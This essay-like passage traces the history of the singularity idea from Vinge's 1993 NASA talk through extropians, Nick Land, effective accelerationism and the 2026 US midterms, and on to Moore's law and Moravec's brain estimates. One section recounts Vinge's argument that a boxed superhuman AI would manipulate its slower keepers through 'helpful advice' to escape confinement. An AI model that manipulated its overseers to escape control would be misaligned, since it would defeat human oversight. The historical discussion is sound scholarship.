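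In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge left the singularity out of the story. The characters have machines that enclose people in a field where no time passes, and according to SF Encyclopedia, they use these fields to skip the period when, the novel implies, the singularity took place. They come out to find nobody else on Earth. Some think that humanity became something greater, others that aliens or a war destroyed it, and they have no way to settle the question. Reason observes that Vinge usually approached the subject this way, through people who had somehow escaped the change.

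### Four routes to the singularity

In March 1993 Vinge gave his fullest account, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

1. Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single mind.
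3. The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhuman.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge thought that having several routes made the outcome more certain. If each of the four had an independent 30% chance of succeeding, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would. But the routes are not independent. Vinge says that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and in a comment added to a later reprint, he wrote that the fourth does too, though indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four could fail together.

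Vinge's dates also come from hardware. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence was similar, from 2005 to 2030. But he also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and thought self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was well beyond the brain's power. The early part of his range therefore looks too optimistic even on his own assumptions.

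Vinge explained why the change would be so fast by comparing ways of solving problems. Most animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could simulate those results faster still would be as far ahead of us as we are of other animals, and it could work on designing a better mind. He thought the crucial step might surprise even the researchers, who would only have been adjusting some parameters.

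### Why he thought nobody could stop or contain it

Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that each advance in automation brings such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that banning it only ensures someone else gets it first.

This argument treats two different situations as one. In "Bookworm, Run!", Pederson would most like neither side to use the device, and he goes ahead only because he expects the Soviets to. A ban that each side could check might satisfy him. But a company that can make more money by automating would gain by breaking a ban whether or not its rivals obeyed it. Vinge's conclusion follows quite easily for the company. For governments that are really afraid, it follows only if they can't verify a ban, and he doesn't discuss verification.

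He also rejected the hope that people could keep a superhuman machine confined. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had popularised the idea of molecular machines, thought people could confine such a machine and use its results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters. He had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

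The prisoner's advantage is smaller than it sounds, because he can learn only as much about his masters as they reveal in five minutes. But the masters benefit from him only if they act on his advice, so they can't make him both useful and perfectly safe.

Vinge thought competition would defeat attempts to build rules into the machine. Rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less capable than unrestricted machines, so people would choose the dangerous ones. AI safety researchers now call this loss of capability an alignment tax. Vinge did not try to estimate how large it would be.

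### Making people smarter instead

Vinge put most of his practical suggestions under the third route, which he called intelligence amplification. He considered it a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because human brains have already solved the hardest problems. He recommended portable access to networks, better software for group work, and implants that might one day connect to the optic nerve. He thought the internet was advancing faster than anything else on his list and might produce the singularity first.

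Vinge also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers. Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and for some years a good player with a program could beat either one alone. Programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little, so in chess, at least, amplification was a stage on the way to programs that play well without one. AI in general has also advanced much faster than brain implants.

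Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer, but he admitted that it wasn't. A reader of his draft warned that it could create a sinister elite. Humans also evolved over millions of years to compete with each other, so he thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an improved human one.

Vinge was troubled even by the prospect of a good outcome. He thought that a mind with a fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so anyone who wanted to live forever would have to keep growing and might end up with little in common with the original person. Superhuman minds might also copy and merge parts of themselves. Our ideas of good and evil assume separate minds that stay more or less the same, and Vinge doubted that they would fit minds like these. This is a better reason for a prediction horizon than the difficulty of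 guessing a cleverer player's next move, because if he was right, we might be asking the wrong questions.

### What to expect if it never came

Vinge wrote that if the singularity were approaching, machines would take over more and more skilled jobs, and new ideas would spread ever faster. When he started writing, his ideas took decades to reach the general public. By 1993 the delay seemed closer to eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

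Vinge expected that if the singularity were not coming, improvements in hardware would start to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. One possible reason was that the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right that no computer program could produce a mind. Another was that single nerve cells do far more computing than most people supposed. A minority at a 1992 workshop thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power, while another minority thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, it would take at most about 20 years to close the smaller gap and about 66 to close the larger one.

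Vinge thought the outcome would look like a golden age with powerful machines and no further progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had forecast something similar in 1969, but said that superhuman intelligence would upset his forecast.

Individual processors stopped getting much faster around 2005, mainly because faster chips became too hot. Manufacturers used more processors in parallel, and total computing power kept growing. The sign Vinge had told people to watch for therefore partly appeared, but for a different reason and without the consequence he expected.

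By 1998 Vinge was more worried about software. He suggested, half seriously, that software might become more effective only in proportion to the logarithm of hardware power, so that each doubling of hardware power would bring the same small improvement. He said a shift from conventional engineering to methods more like biology would be a sign that the singularity was coming after all. He thought that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described as animals. This prediction has held up well, since developers now train the leading AI systems and often can't explain how they work.

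### What the reference list shows

Nine of the thirty entries in Vinge's 1993 reference list are works of science fiction, two of them his own. He cites Greg Bear's "Blood Music" for a transformation that takes only hours, and Frank Herbert's *Dune* for a law against thinking machines. He takes the history from Ulam and Good, the hardware trend from Moravec, the case for confinement from Drexler, and the alternative future from Stent.

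One entry suggests that Good influenced Vinge early. Vinge attributes to Good a "Meta-Golden Rule", to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He clearly remembered hearing about it in the 1960s, but couldn't find where Good had written it and asked readers for help.

The list omits Turing, Heinz von Foerster and Stanisław Lem, but they may still have influenced Vinge. It also omits Licklider and Ashby, and he later said that he owed those two a good deal. He also told Strange Horizons that the basic idea arises naturally and that most people who think about technical progress run into it independently.

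### The argument of September 1998

Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity tended to wander, so he tried to focus one on Vinge's version. He invited 34 people, including Good, to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the debate then moved to the extropians' mailing list for two weeks.

Hanson objected most strongly to Vinge's comparison of humans to goldfish. A goldfish doesn't understand people, he argued, because it can't understand anything abstract. Humans understand abstractions and have already learned a lot about minds in general from computer science and psychology. He saw no reason why someone couldn't explain a superhuman mind to us in outline. He thought the future becomes gradually harder to predict as the possibilities multiply, with no sharp point beyond which we can predict nothing.

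The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the strong claim was also harmful, because if we can know nothing about what comes after the singularity, we have no reason to try to make it go well. He thought some forecasts were fairly safe, such as that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. What it did there would depend on its values, which would come from its creators unless they made a serious mistake. He thought a superintelligence whose sole goal was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible was implausible only because nobody would have a reason to build one. Five years later he used a similar example about paperclips, which became famous in discussions of AI risk.

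In a post collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that even insects predict some of what people do. Butterflies avoid us, and lice and cockroaches live off us successfully. He concluded that we might likewise predict the simpler aspects of superhuman behaviour without understanding the rest.

Finney's examples show that a prediction horizon need not hide everything. But a butterfly that knows to avoid a hand doesn't foresee insecticide, so the things people can still predict may not be the ones that matter most. Vinge's own comparison with a black hole also implies that some things can be predicted and others can't, since an outside observer can measure the hole's mass, spin and electric charge but learns nothing else about what fell in.

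Under this pressure, Vinge retreated in a post of 16 September to two points, that superhuman intelligence seems achievable if progress continues and that it would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also described a mind only slightly deeper than ours at its conscious level but drawing on a far larger society of unconscious parts. People might understand such a mind fairly well.

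Hanson had already written that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally. But Hanson became frustrated that Vinge wouldn't defend his opinions about how soon and how fast the change would come. Finney and colleagues record that Hanson ended up thinking Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that superhuman minds would bring big changes.

That is roughly fair to what Vinge defended in 1998, but he used the strong version in public before and after that. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, reproduced by Elon University, he said that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) said that events after the singularity would be as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, though he spent the rest of the talk on futures without a singularity.

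His post also distinguished a sudden "hard takeoff" from a gradual "soft takeoff", terms that AI researchers still use. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff that started among large numbers of small connected devices. He thought the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage complex software.

Another participant, Damien Sullivan, thought the singularity had already happened. Large companies and markets do things no single person can understand, and can reorganise themselves. On this view, direct links between brains would transform people's lives but change the larger system much less. Companies are a good counterexample to the claim that anything superhuman must be unintelligible. However, they still depend on human thought at every step, and Vinge's singularity would remove that dependence.

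### Vinge's way round the problem

Campbell was not entirely right. Broderick remarks that the problem has rarely stopped novelists, since they can at least describe the accelerating change that leads up to a singularity.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge changed the laws of nature so that how intelligent anything can become depends on its place in the galaxy. Near the centre, even human-level thought is impossible. Earth lies in the next zone, where minds like ours can exist but superhuman ones can't. Farther out, ships can travel faster than light, and at the outer edge superhuman Powers arise. Vinge told *Lightspeed* that this was a "magical assumption", which let him put several kinds of science fiction into one universe. The Powers can destroy civilisations, but the main characters are people and aliens whom readers can understand.

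The novel also illustrates his ideas about the self through the Tines, doglike animals that can think like people only in small packs, whose members share thoughts by sound. When one member dies and another joins, the pack becomes a somewhat different person. Vinge had noticed that the group minds in earlier fiction, such as Stapledon's *Star Maker*, were nearly always huge. His small ones let readers see what it might be like to merge or divide a mind.

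He used the zones again in *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), where people have spread between the stars but have never built a superhuman mind. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, uses the novel to illustrate a future in which hardware and software have stopped improving. Programmers in that future mostly dig through ancient code for something they can reuse. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* points out the novel's long irony, that readers know something about this universe that the characters will never discover. At the end, the travellers plan their next voyage in the wrong direction.

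### MacLeod, Egan and Stross

By the 1990s other writers had started to make fun of the idea. In 1994 the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* described it as an illness whose victims talked excitedly about the singularity and dismissed genetic engineering as obsolete.

The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod took the idea more seriously but did not treat it as inevitable. In *The Stone Canal* (1996), a character looks forward to people controlling the singularity as they learned to control fire. In *The Cassini Division* (1998), uploaded human minds have taken over Jupiter. They thought so fast that many went mad or lost themselves in virtual worlds, and their descendants attack other people's computers with viruses. The socialist society in the rest of the solar system uses non-electronic computers, which the viruses can't infect, and its defenders plan to bombard Jupiter with comets.

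MacLeod's novel is usually cited as the source of the joke that the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to the belief of some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. The joke has probably had more influence than the plot, but MacLeod makes a better argument in the plot, which is that superhuman speed doesn't guarantee sanity or lasting success, and that slower people may still have physical advantages. Vinge had partly anticipated this when he guessed that a mind that was merely very fast would burn out within a few weeks.

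Greg Egan, an Australian novelist with a degree in mathematics, wrote about many of the same technologies without a singularity. In *Permutation City* (1994), mid-twenty-first-century computers can simulate a human mind, but only at about one-seventeenth the speed of a living brain. In *Diaspora* (1997), software minds live hundreds of times faster than people with bodies and can edit their own personalities. They still have to work hard at mathematics and physics, and none of them sets off an intelligence explosion.

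Egan's novels fit Hanson's view that a mind capable of general reasoning can in principle understand other minds, given enough time and memory. They don't prove it, since a novelist can make a self-editing mind as comprehensible as he likes. But Vinge took Egan's work seriously, saying in 1998 that some of the stories had made him realise his own form of optimism might be "homey and conservative".

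In *Accelerando* (2005), Charles Stross tried to do what Campbell had said nobody could do. The book follows three generations of one family through the singularity. Vinge told Lightspeed that it was probably the most courageous attempt of its kind, but added that Stross did not seriously claim the world would be like the later chapters, which reach the 2070s.

In the novel, machines take apart the inner planets and turn them into layers of computers around the sun. Much of the superhuman intelligence grows out of automated companies and financial software, which trade under rules so complicated that nobody can take part and remain human. Stross therefore took an idea like Sullivan's and removed the people from the companies. Humanity's successors have no grand purpose and inherit the habits of business, including fraud. But SF Encyclopedia notes that the characters who witness these changes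 from outside keep their essential humanity, in line with Campbell's rule.

Stross also disagreed with one of the forecasts that Bostrom had considered safe. Stross's superhuman minds mostly stay close to their own star, because moving away would cut them off from the fast communication they depend on. Either writer could be right. Their disagreement suggests that even simple predictions about superhuman minds depend on what those minds value, as Bostrom himself had said.

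### What passed back to researchers

Comments from the 1998 exchange reached an academic audience when Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted them as a book chapter, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

More surprisingly, the wiki entry *Vinge law*, on a site devoted to rationality and AI, quotes Vinge's account of Campbell's letter at length. Researchers turned the same difficulty into a technical problem called Vingean reflection. A machine that designs a successor more intelligent than itself can't predict each of the successor's actions, because if it could, it would already be as intelligent. The first machine therefore needs some way to be confident that those actions will serve its own goals, even though it doesn't know what the actions will be.

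## Libertarians, accelerationists and the singularity as a political cause, since 1988

Vernor Vinge thought that the singularity, if it was possible at all, would come whether or not anybody wanted it. Other people turned his forecast into a political cause, because they wanted the singularity to happen or at least wanted a say in how it came. They disagreed about whether to leave it to markets to bring it about, and even about whether human beings needed to survive it.

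### The extropians and order without a planner

Max More studied philosophy at Oxford and started the cryonics movement in England before moving to California for a doctorate, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. Cryonicists freeze people who have just died, hoping that doctors will one day revive them. In 1988 More co-founded *Extropy*, which Goertzel (2010) calls the original transhumanist magazine. He then set up the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell, who had proposed the word "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. More (1996) recalled in a post to their email list that it had begun in August 1991. Robin Hanson, Hal Finney, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued there in the 1990s.

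*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) gave the movement five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The singularity was not one of them, and More mentioned it only once, as something that technology was leading to "in the eyes of some of us".

The political principle was spontaneous order, which came mainly from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued that nobody can plan an economy because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. If a tin mine floods, for example, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though most never hear about the mine. More (1991) added in *Order Without Orderers* that much useful knowledge is skill that people can't put into words, and that official statistics are out of date by the time anyone can use them.

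Max More saw the same pattern in evolution, in the brain and in neural networks. He cited a proposal by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler that computer programs should bid against each other for memory, paying more at busy times. He thought such markets could also coordinate the parts of an artificial mind.

He concluded that governments should stop regulating experiments that people perform on themselves, and that abolishing the US Food and Drug Administration would be a good start. He also thought that no committee of experts should direct humanity's transformation, because people trying many different paths would find things the committee would miss. The only rule he wanted was that no one interfere with anyone else's path.

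But an order that arises without design isn't necessarily good for anyone. Evolution produced the malaria parasite as well as the brain. Sarah Marr, a member of the list, raised a similar objection in August 1996, when she doubted that all spontaneous orders fit the extropian ideal (quoted in Forste 1996). That month More wrote that he would replace the principle with "Self-Ownership", and that his uncertainty about what to do with it had delayed the next version of the document.

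### Drexler's machines and Vinge's anarchists

Drexler had a larger influence through his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which More cited and put on his reading list. Its central idea is the assembler, which the *Lexicon of Terms*, a glossary of transhumanist vocabulary, describes as a programmable molecular machine that could build almost any structure atom by atom. Cryonicists needed such machines because freezing damages cells, and only very small machines could plausibly repair them one at a time.

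Molecular assemblers also affect how sudden a singularity could be, since a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours still has to wait for factories. In the 1998 debate collected in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligence and nanotechnology would each fairly soon lead to the other. He thought a singularity might still happen without nanotechnology, but nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days.

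Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that a machine's own atoms would get in the way of the ones it was placing. Drexler answered that living cells already build large molecules with molecular machinery. Cells prove that some such machines are possible, but not that one could build almost anything.

More's reading list documents several other influences, including Ayn Rand, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues that private companies could replace even the police and the courts. It also includes Vinge's story "The Ungoverned" (1985), set in a future Kansas without a government, where people pay competing companies for protection. When the neighbouring Republic of New Mexico invades, it finds no government that can surrender, and it runs into a farmer who owns nuclear weapons.

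More listed the story as part of *Across Realtime*, a volume that also contains *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge's novel about the vanished human race, so readers could find the stateless society and the singularity in the same book, with the same detective in both. The two ideas have no logical connection, and in Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" two rival governments develop the dangerous technology.

List members also used the fiction to fill gaps in Vinge's essay. In 1997 one member complained that he remembered nothing in the essay about hive minds or the web becoming intelligent. Clemmensen (1997) agreed that Vinge's work was older than the web and recommended *True Names*.

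### Markets or design

The word "singularitarian" also came from this group. The glossary credits it to the writer Mark Plus, who used it in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky gave it a stricter meaning.

Yudkowsky told other list members in November 1996 that he had first met the idea in Vinge's afterword to "Bookworm, Run!". He didn't want to present it as part of extropianism, and wrote, "We are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon," in a message quoted by Twirlip of Greymist (1996), an alias apparently taken from a Vinge novel. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) then redefined a singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", which excluded people who merely expected one.

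Yudkowsky's definition also excluded anyone who wanted to become the only superhuman and leave everybody else behind, because singularitarians had to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. He noted that several transhumanist philosophies were founded on selfishness, and blamed this partly on "technocapitalist philosophies" that had overreacted to communism. In the same year he founded an institute to work on the singularity directly.

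More was moving in the other direction, and wrote in the 1998 debate that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money, experiments, and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, and he expected a similar delay. Alexander Chislenko, another participant, hoped for "a free-market Society of Mind", in which many different agents would cooperate without coercion. But if Bostrom was right that a superintelligence would get its values from its creators, somebody had to choose those values well.

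This political disagreement depended heavily on a factual one. If superhuman minds arrive gradually and in large numbers, none of them can safely ignore the others, and More's rule of non-interference might hold. If one gets far ahead, it doesn't need to trade with anyone. More's main remedy for violations was to make the offender pay compensation, which is useless after a mistake that kills everybody. Prices don't help much either, because a company can learn from them what its customers will pay for, but not how likely the product is to destroy them.

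The designers would have to know what billions of people want in order to choose values for a mind that will affect everyone, and people can't put much of that knowledge into words. Hayek would have recognised this problem. Yudkowsky partly saw it, since he hoped a friendly AI would respect each person's own choices.

### Nick Land and capital as the runaway mind

In 1995 More told the Ottawa Citizen that research on self-organisation pointed to "a system without people in the middle", by which he meant one without officials in charge. Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick in England, had already imagined a system with no people in it.

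*Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a *New Yorker* profile copied by Kritik Bakis, describes Nick Land giving his talk "Meltdown" in 1994, twitching slightly and sometimes dropping to a whisper. The talk begins with the claim that "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity", which Land traced back to the Renaissance. Land also wrote that year, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", a line quoted in d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

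Land's argument is fairly simple, though his prose is deliberately difficult. He says that profits pay for better machines, which bring more profits, and that anyone who refuses to take part loses to somebody who does. The process breaks down whatever slows it, such as old customs and national borders, and eventually removes the need for human workers. Markets then start to produce intelligence itself and no longer need people to direct them. In Land's version, the intelligence explosion began about five centuries ago and capitalism as a whole grows more intelligent, whereas I. J. Good's begins when someone builds a particular machine.

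In *Cyberpositive*, Sadie Plant and Nick Land (1994) connected this to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Engineers usually want negative feedback, such as a thermostat turning off the heating when a room gets warm. Plant and Land were interested in positive feedback, where each change causes more of the same. They pointed to global warming, software viruses and collapsing nation states, and called their time "an age of crackups and melt-downs".

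Some accelerationist ideas came from Karl Marx. In an 1848 speech, he said he favoured free trade because it "hastens the social revolution", as Homeland Security Newswire's *Accelerationism and the ‘Post-Labor’ Dystopia* recounts. His notebooks also describe factories where workers merely tend a system of machines. But he expected capitalism to break down and the workers to take over the machines.

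The French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari were a closer source. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), they argued that capitalism releases forces that it then has to restrain, and asked whether revolutionaries should push the market further in its own direction instead of resisting it. Land kept the idea of pushing the market further but dropped the goal of revolution. He took much of his imagery from cyberpunk fiction such as William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), in which an artificial intelligence manipulates people into removing the limits on it. His source for the word "singularity" is less clear. Vinge had given his NASA talk the year before, but Land's use of the same word doesn't show that he had read it.

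Land's feedback loop is real, since companies do reinvest profits in better machines, but his claim that it must lead to a superhuman mind that discards humanity is doubtful. Markets reward whatever buyers will pay for, and so far all the buyers have been people or organisations run by people. Machines could replace those buyers only if they owned things and traded with each other, as they do in Charles Stross's *Accelerando*. Land assumed that competition would bring this about, but people write the laws about who can own property, and "Meltdown" gives no good reason why people would have to lose control of those laws.

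In 1995 Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at Warwick, and Land led it after she left. According to a partly fictional text published by Urbanomic, the university ejected the group from the philosophy department in 1997. The group mixed theory with horror stories and dance music, and used the word "hyperstition" for fictions that help make themselves real. A forecast of superhuman AI can work this way by persuading investors to fund the research, though it can't make the research succeed.

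### Replies from the left

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who taught at the University of Westminster, attacked the Californian version of these ideas in *The Californian Ideology* (1995). They published it in the magazine *Mute* and on the nettime mailing list. Barbrook discusses its inspiration, *The German Ideology* by Marx and Engels, with Schneider in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023), an interview.

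According to Barcan's *Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron*, the pair's essay described a "virtual class" of well-paid technical workers and entrepreneurs, with *Wired* magazine as its bible. In their account, this class had combined the hippies' dislike of authority with free-market economics and believed that technology would bring freedom more or less automatically. The pair's essay refers to the extropians as a cult.

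The best argument in Barbrook and Cameron's essay was that the people who wanted government out of the way owed it a great deal. The US Defense Department paid for the network that became the internet, and military contracts built up much of California's electronics industry. An extropian could reply that progress would have been faster without the state, and More did say that a pure free market had never existed. But he then couldn't cite the computer industry as evidence that one works. Silicon Valley's enthusiasts dismissed the essay as the work of "looney lefties", according to the description of its reissue in *The Internet Revolution*.

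Another group on the left wanted to take over the machinery. The critic Benjamin Noys gave accelerationism its present name in 2010. He took it from a 1967 novel by Roger Zelazny in which revolutionaries want to use technology to raise society to a higher level. Noys meant the name as a criticism, but Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek adopted it for a manifesto in 2013.

In an essay for e-flux, Williams described Land's "hypnotizing belief" that capitalist speed alone could bring about a technological singularity. He and Srnicek argued that capitalism now held technology back, producing slightly better phones when the same technology could free people from most work. They wanted full automation, a basic income for everyone, and economic planning with modern computers. One of their models was Cybersyn, a Chilean project of the early 1970s that used telex machines and a computer to help manage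 nationalised factories.

Not all of More's reasons support his claim that planners would fail however much data they could process. Faster computers and better sensors could solve the problem of late statistics. They would help much less with people who have a motive to mislead the planner, or who know how to do something but can't explain it. Cybersyn does little to settle the question, because it was unfinished when a military coup ended it in 1973.

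Left accelerationists wanted faster technological change without the market. They mostly did not want a singularity either, since they expected people to keep control of technology's direction.

### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced a new movement, effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that many of the first readers had no idea what it meant. The name parodies effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and whose members worry a lot about dangerous AI. According to Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, *Forbes* revealed in 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

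*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by beff, gives the fullest statement of the theory. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by a source of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. It argues that life, intelligence and companies are successively better ways of doing this, and that capitalism is "a form of intelligence" that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. It concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process toward its limit, the "technocapital singularity". A footnote credits Land with the view of capitalism as intelligence.

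The physics doesn't support the politics, because even if the universe did favour certain outcomes, that wouldn't make them good. A forest fire also turns stored energy into waste heat very quickly, and nobody thinks we should help it spread. One reader of the notes replied that a doctor could use the same reasoning to leave a cancer untreated, because the patient's body would feed other living things.

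The notes also use Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from biology, to argue against regulation. Under the theorem, a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. Suppose that half of a population leaves one offspring each, the other half leaves three, and offspring reproduce at the same rate as their parents. The average is 2. In the next generation, three-quarters of the population leaves three offspring each, so the average rises to 2.5, and in the generation after that it reaches 2.8. If everyone had left two offspring, the average would have stayed at 2. Beff concludes that governments should not suppress variety.

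But the average in this example approaches 3 and then stops rising, because selection uses up the variety it depends on. A market also loses variety when one company drives out its rivals, so the theorem could justify breaking up monopolies as easily as leaving companies alone. "Fitness" here also means only the number of copies, so something harmful, such as a computer virus, can have high fitness.

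The conclusion about planners is close to More's. In 2023, Roose noticed the likeness to the extropians in *The Automation Race*, but the notes mention neither More nor Hayek. They also reject the extropian goal, shared by More, of individual people living for a very long time and improving themselves; beff has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

On that point e/acc is closer to Land, though much more cheerful. Science and Culture's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes the philosopher Vincent Lê, who thinks Land's ideas "radically diverge" from today's accelerationism. According to Lê, Land wanted to attack the belief that the universe revolves around humans. Beff, by contrast, expects the universe to reward civilisation for growing.

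The old split over markets also returned. In a comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a reader of the forum LessWrong wrote that the accelerationists and their opponents differ mainly over whether markets will make AI safe by themselves.

### Andreessen's manifesto and the elections of 2026

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Mother Jones' *Meet the Silicon Valley CEOs who say greed is good* (2023) quotes his claim that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic". As evidence, he cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create. That is a good reason to welcome most inventions, but the estimate is an average over past technologies, so it is weak evidence about one that might be unusually dangerous.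 Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the movement's enemies, and argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

In the manifesto, Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, though he insists that this machine is good for people. He also recommends Hayek, David Friedman, Ray Kurzweil and the Beff Jezos account. His reading list thus combines the free-market writers of the 1990s with Land's runaway capital, but it doesn't include Vinge or More.

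By 2026 people with these views had money and access to government. Xataka credits the investor David Sacks with bringing them into the White House. Even so, in June President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary evaluations of the most advanced AI models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Leading the Future, a political funding network that Andreessen backs, asked for light federal regulation, a much milder position than e/acc's demand for no guardrails. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

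The November results were mixed for the network and bad for its cause. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates won. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has support from Anthropic, spent over $63 million and won 10 of 17 races. These rates aren't comparable, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a June primary, but the politicians who wrote Colorado's and California's laws both won seats in Congress.

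Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the industry's committees changed tactics before the vote because of hostility in both parties. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats then won control of Congress, helped by anger about data centres. In an exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Few of them were probably voting on a technocapital singularity, but Andreessen's programme depends on governments leaving AI companies alone, and that became harder to secure in 2026.

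## Moore's law, Moravec and Kurzweil, since 1965

Ray Kurzweil's case for the singularity relies heavily on graphs. He and the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to predict when machine intelligence would arrive, much as Henry Adams had tried to date future turning points in history. They had better data than Adams, and the best of it came from computer chips.

### What Moore counted

Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip company. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components engineers should put on a chip to make each one as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but also makes a fault more likely, so the cost per component is lowest somewhere in between. The best number was about 50 in 1965, and Moore said it had roughly doubled every year.

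In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn a line through five points, for 1959 to 1964. The number of components had been doubling about every year, and he thought that rate would stay nearly constant for at least ten years. Sixteen doublings from a single component in 1959 give 65,536. In 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years. The engineer Carver Mead named the prediction Moore's law.

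Moore's article doesn't mention brains or thinking machines. The museum calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because engineers worked to keep up with it. It is not a law of nature, and it can last only as long as somebody finds the work worth paying for.

### How Moravec measured a brain

Moravec came to the subject as a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, when his robots could hardly see. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he blamed slow computers. He gave the arithmetic in a later version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). The eye handles about ten pictures a second, each with a million points. Moravec supposed that the visual system performs about a thousand simple operations on each picture, such as finding edges, which makes 10,000 whole-picture operations a second. The PDP-10, the usual computer for AI research, needed at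 least 160 seconds for one such operation. That made it 1.6 million times too slow, or about 100,000 times if some operations could skip parts of the picture.

Moravec thought engineers could close the gap in ten years. He also thought faster computers would help people write better programs, which would start out as "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement".

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976) is an unsigned reply, probably by Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, whose initials are in the file name. The critic doubted that even a billion times more power would be enough with the ideas then available. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so the critic argued that if he knew how to process a picture by brute force,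 he could demonstrate the method running slowly.

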